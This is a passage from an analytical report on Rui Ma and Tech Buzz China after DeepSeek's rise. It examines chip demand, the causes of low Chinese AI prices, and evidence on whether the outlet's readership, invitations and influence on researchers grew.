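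Patel and colleagues, who had less to gain from the Jevons paradox argument, called it overhyped but closer to reality than the idea that the world now had too many chips. They reported that H100 prices were already rising as people tried to run DeepSeek's models.

Demand has since gone the way they expected. AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* describes capital spending by the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies, as heading toward a trillion dollars. DeepSeek is also investing in computing power, which was the priority of its October 2026 funding round, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). The company is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. An analyst quoted in the article believed that the models DeepSeek is training have passed 2 trillion parameters, about three times the size of V3.

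Demand for chips grew in the 22 months after January 2025, so investors who sold that month because they expected it to shrink were wrong about that period. Cheap AI may not have caused the growth, because the companies were also competing to build larger models, which would have required more chips whatever DeepSeek had done. AI Proem says most of the American spending is financed with debt and depends on a few AI laboratories as customers, so it could fall quickly if those laboratories' revenue slowed.

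### Ma's explanation of low prices

No known statement by Ma from early 2025 addresses DeepSeek's training cost or the fall in share prices. She explained why Chinese AI is cheap in her October 2026 interview with Leong, but she was talking about the price users pay.

She told him that China wants intelligence that is "too cheap to meter", and that part of the reason is "simply market reality". Chinese customers are very sensitive to price because incomes are much lower than in many developed countries. Manufacturing also makes up a larger share of the economy and the workforce. Leong's introduction summarises the rest of her case as "brutal domestic competition rather than an export plan". She may also make the point about price sensitivity in AI Proem's *Investment themes from China's internet era to AI era*, an undated interview in which one segment is headed "Willingness to pay for LLMs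 isn't there".

The history of Chinese prices supports her on competition. When the price war began in May 2024, DeepSeek had little business abroad, and the companies that responded were Chinese. Two years later, they were still cutting prices. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reported that companies were offering discounts to gain market share in China, and that analysts expected further cuts as the models became more alike and cheaper to run. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) found that Chinese laboratories had cut some prices by as much as 99% in six months.

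Other analysts do see a plan to win foreign customers. *China’s AI competition strategy*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that researches China, describes cheap tokens as a strategy to gain global market share and warns that Europe could become dependent on Chinese models. DeepSeek's prices make that a reasonable worry. In May 2026 it made a 75% discount on its flagship model permanent, which left the model more than ten times cheaper than OpenAI's, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek slashes price of flagship model*. Semafor also quoted two experts in Taiwan who expected Chinese companies to sell a good-enough product for less until their rivals could no longer charge a premium.

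The two explanations are compatible, since competition at home can push prices down and companies can then use the low prices to sell abroad. But Ma better explains why the price cuts started, and MERICS describes how companies have used them since.

Her emphasis on price-sensitive customers fits DeepSeek less well. If its customers left over small price differences, Liang would be wrong to believe that he could double his prices and lose little business. DeepSeek later raised its prices, and its annualised revenue more than doubled within a few months to $1 billion, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. Many of its customers may be foreign companies that compare its prices with American ones and would still find it cheap at twice the price. Zhou found at least one other Chinese laboratory betting that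 it could charge as much as the leading American ones.

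## Whether the episode raised Tech Buzz China's standing

DeepSeek's sudden fame created work for people who could explain Chinese AI in English, and Tech Buzz China received some of it. Hosts invited Ma to discuss DeepSeek in 2025, and by 2026 international news outlets were featuring her company. But investors in Chinese technology had known her for years, and there is no evidence connecting the later attention to her posts of 27 January and 14 March.

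A higher profile could mean more readers, more invitations and quotations, or more influence on what AI researchers and policy specialists believe. These don't always go together. A regular podcast guest may change few minds, and a newsletter with few readers can strongly affect opinion if influential people cite it.

### Readers and customers

No subscriber counts for the newsletter are available from both late 2024 and a few months later, which would be the best evidence of a larger readership. There are also no dated counts of Ma's followers on X. *Tech Buzz China Insider* had "thousands of subscribers" by April 2024, according to Motherbase's directory entry *Tech Buzz China*. Around May 2026, Reletter listed it with "hundreds of paid subscribers". These two figures cannot show a rise or a fall because the first covers everyone on the mailing list and the second only those who pay.

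The later figure gives an idea of the newsletter's size. Jeff Ding's ChinAI is in the same range, according to Reletter's *ChinAI Newsletter*, although Ding publishes every issue for free and asks readers for voluntary support. Tech Buzz China charged $250 a year when it relaunched its paid newsletter, some time before April 2024. At that price, "hundreds" of subscribers would bring in between $25,000 and $250,000 a year.

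Ma may have a more enthusiastic following than her outlet. The five recent issues of *Tech Buzz China Insider* in Reletter's directory had 6 to 39 likes each, while four posts in her free personal newsletter had 39 to 140, according to Reletter's *Rui's Substack*. *Insider*'s paywall probably explains part of the difference. The personal posts were about manufacturing, electricity for AI, Chinese scientists' predictions for 2049 and a trip for investors, so DeepSeek did not attract those readers.

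Ma founded Tech Buzz China to "educate and consult investors, funds, and entrepreneurs", in ChinaFile's words, and the business still depends on them. Its partner Six Degrees Intelligence is an expert network, a firm that arranges paid interviews with industry insiders, and the relaunched newsletter based its articles on those interviews. Ma told Leong that she spends two to four weeks each quarter in China and takes many investors and executives there. Most of them go because China's economy is so large that its companies affect what they already own, not because they want to buy into Chinese companies.

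The trips are the clearest sign of demand. One took investors to Beijing, Shanghai, Hefei and Shenzhen in five days. In May 2026 the technology magazine Rest of World featured Tech Buzz China in an article about how China's rise in technology was creating "a new kind of tourism". In July 2026 a related project brought more than 50 parents and students from six countries to see robots, driverless vans and factories (Tech Buzz China and Ma, 2026, *WAIC 2026*). There are no figures from earlier years for comparison, and other organisers may have benefited just as much.

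### Invitations and press coverage

Nobody has published a full list of Ma's appearances before and after January 2025, so a rise in invitations cannot be measured. Some hosts did want her to explain DeepSeek. In spring 2025 WPIC, a company that helps foreign brands sell in Asia, interviewed her for its podcast, The Negotiation. She discussed DeepSeek, open-source AI in China, Alibaba, Baidu and the start-up Manus over two episodes.

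On 22 August Ma joined a panel in a webinar series called "China's DeepSeek Moment", with the technology analyst Paul Triolo and Selina Xu, who leads work on China and AI policy in the office of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. The panel discussed chips, robots and the adoption of AI, and ended by predicting where the next breakthrough like DeepSeek's would come from. Asia Society's *China's Tech Front* (2025) introduces Ma as chief operating officer of AlphaWatch.AI and does not mention Tech Buzz China, so the invitation is better evidence of her own standing than of her outlet's.

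The job title also makes it more likely that AlphaWatch.AI was the unnamed start-up where Ma spent two years. If so, she was working there when DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, because the two years included August 2025 and were over by October 2026, so they began no later than October 2024.

DeepSeek may have first led editors to Ma, but most of the later attention was about other subjects. After the World AI Conference in Shanghai, she described what she had seen there in *Inside China's AI Boom*, an Into Asia podcast episode. In spring 2026 the newsletter told subscribers about an appearance on the BBC podcast Asia Specific to discuss Meta's deal for Manus, and a conversation with Analytics India Magazine. In May it also listed a Wired feature on a Chinese company that makes robot hands.

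Ma had received similar invitations before 2025. She had appeared on Acquired, a popular American podcast about company history, and Leong had interviewed her about China's technology giants in 2023. The American venture capital firm a16z lists her as an author for its magazine, Future. Her biography there lists 16 years of experience, compared with "nearly two decades" in WPIC's, so the a16z biography was probably written several years before DeepSeek's rise.

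Grace Shao writes in AI Proem that Ma "needs no introduction" to long-term investors and journalists who follow Chinese technology. Shao later helped with a Tech Buzz China project, so this is praise from a colleague, but the earlier invitations support it. Among specialists, a commentator they already know has less to gain from a news event than an unknown one. DeepSeek may have introduced Ma to people who had never followed China, but there is no way to count them.

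Interest in Chinese AI was also growing. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) calls 2025 "a year for the history books for the Chinese AI beat". Most people writing about Chinese AI in English probably found more readers that year. Tech Buzz China's standing rose only if it gained more than its competitors did, and the available figures don't allow that comparison.

### A different outlet from the one of 2023

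Tech Buzz China was changing during these years, which makes the effect of DeepSeek harder to isolate. When it relaunched its paid newsletter, it told subscribers that Ma would step back to focus on investing in young start-ups, which she called her "real core skillset". Ed Sander and Freya Zhang became the main writers. Ma stayed as consulting editor, helping to choose subjects and doing the final edit.

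It is unclear whether this arrangement still held in January 2025. If it did, readers who discovered the newsletter that winter were mostly reading Sander and Zhang. By July 2026 Ma was sharing a byline again.

The outlet did cover DeepSeek at some length in early 2025. *Forget the Leaderboard* (Tech Buzz China, 2026), which looks back over its work, dates the outlet's profile of DeepSeek's "playbook for rewriting the rules of the AI game" to March 2025. The profile adds a third item to the dated record, but its writer is unknown, so it can't be attributed to Ma. It was also late, since ChinaTalk had published its translation of Liang's long interview about four months earlier, when far fewer people were looking for one.

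The retrospective also documents the change of subject that Ma described to Leong. The relaunch opened with a report of more than 6,500 words on the social commerce platform Xiaohongshu. After the DeepSeek profile, Tech Buzz China published a study of consumer AI apps in October 2025 and one of China's chip strategy in January 2026. Of the five recent issues in Reletter's directory, two are about humanoid robots, one about AI agents, and one about Alibaba building its shopping service into its AI app.

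The fifth is about competition in grocery delivery between Meituan, Alibaba and JD.com, and in July the newsletter also covered the carmaker BYD and the warehouse chain Sam's Club. So the change is slightly less complete than Ma suggested.

She told Leong the change was a response to the market. AI, robotics and deep tech had come to dominate discussion in both countries, and companies in those sectors were the ones going public. She did not mention DeepSeek as a reason. An outlet that moved from shopping to AI in these years would have received more invitations to talk about AI even if it had never written about DeepSeek.

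The new coverage includes some original reporting, which gives journalists a better reason to call Ma than a joke about the New Year holiday. For the 2026 World AI Conference, she and Tech Buzz China used a survey of 119 people in the industry by their partner, the Shenzhen Robotics Association. Of these, 88% thought that the AI models controlling robots had improved, but 57% found most of the demonstrations fairly ordinary. Ma published the 57% figure even though she sells trips to see this technology.

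### Influence on researchers and policy specialists

Influence would show up in citations, reading lists and acknowledgements. The best early example for Ma is in the magazine The Wire China, whose *China's AI Industry* thanks her for her comments, alongside Matt Sheehan, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao. The magazine responded to the DeepSeek shock with a guide to 52 people shaping Chinese AI, which it announced in its newsletter of 9 February 2025, *The Next DeepSeek?*, less than two weeks after Ma's joke.

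Sheehan studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2023 article with Xiao and Ding that Chinese AI was weaker than it looked. The magazine's editors evidently thought Ma's knowledge belonged beside theirs. However, Ma had already been a columnist for the magazine, so the editors didn't need her DeepSeek posts to find her. The acknowledgement is not evidence that the other three read her work.

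The guide later appeared in *China x AI Reference List* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a long list of resources on the Effective Altruism Forum for people learning about China, AI safety and policy. Ma's comments may therefore have reached readers concerned with AI safety without her name on them. For regular reading, the list recommends newsletters including ChinaTalk, ChinAI and Recode China AI, but not Tech Buzz China.

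Its section on R1 has articles from three American think tanks, one from The Wire China and one by Amodei of Anthropic. All five discuss what DeepSeek meant for American export controls on chips. That was the main policy question at the time, and neither of Ma's dated posts was about it.

ChinaTalk had a much more visible effect in the same weeks. The notes it translated on 28 January gave English readers claims to debate. The participants rejected the figure of 50,000 chips and thought DeepSeek had 10,000 A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s. They estimated that a company following others needs about a tenth of the computing power the pioneer needed. They reported that developers had not yet moved to DeepSeek in large numbers, because the leading closed models were better at following coding instructions.

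Mowshowitz, whose newsletter is popular among people who worry about AI safety, discussed this translation in his own post that Wednesday, three days after the private meeting in China. He used the point about followers to argue that DeepSeek was still chasing the leaders, except in efficiency.

Neither ChinaTalk nor Mowshowitz is known to have cited Ma on DeepSeek during those weeks. Mowshowitz's post consists largely of other people's remarks on X, with his replies, so he could have included hers. But he was looking for arguments about costs, chips and what would happen next, and her post that Monday contained none. Policy readers were also getting their explanations elsewhere. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, referred its newsletter readers to the DeepSeek FAQ by Stratechery, a technology and business newsletter.

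Ma's outlook may also limit her appeal to people who worry about AI safety. She told Leong that she was a "techno-optimist" and that an online quiz had classed her as a defensive accelerationist, roughly someone who wants technology to advance quickly, especially where it protects people. She expects AI to be more useful as a defence against "bad actors" and doesn't think it will take over and destroy the world, which many of Mowshowitz's readers fear. Her work is mainly about who will profit from AI and how factories will use it, though her outlook doesn't make her a worse guide to Chinese companies.

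The project most likely to interest researchers is the *China AI Atlas*, a free interactive guide that Tech Buzz China launched on 29 May 2026. It covers ten active laboratories and two that have stopped competing at the frontier, along with their investors, prices and staff. Its credits list AI Proem for reviews and suggestions, and the China Research Collective for analysing the careers of people with AI doctorates.

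About 63% of the researchers in the Atlas studied in China, and DeepSeek's core research team was educated entirely there. Around 79% of people who earn AI doctorates in China stay in the country. Those who leave tend to return after seven to ten years, so a low rate of return among recent graduates doesn't mean they have left for good. If these findings are right, American limits on visas or foreign study would do little to reduce China's supply of AI researchers.

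However, the Atlas covers only 61 researchers, according to its front page, *Fast context for a fast-moving field*, so 63% is about 38 people. Tech Buzz China's staff chose whom to include and looked for prominent figures at leading laboratories, who may have had quite different careers from the thousands of engineers working under them. Tech Buzz China describes the Atlas as an early version and asks readers for corrections. No policy paper or AI safety publication is yet known to have cited it.
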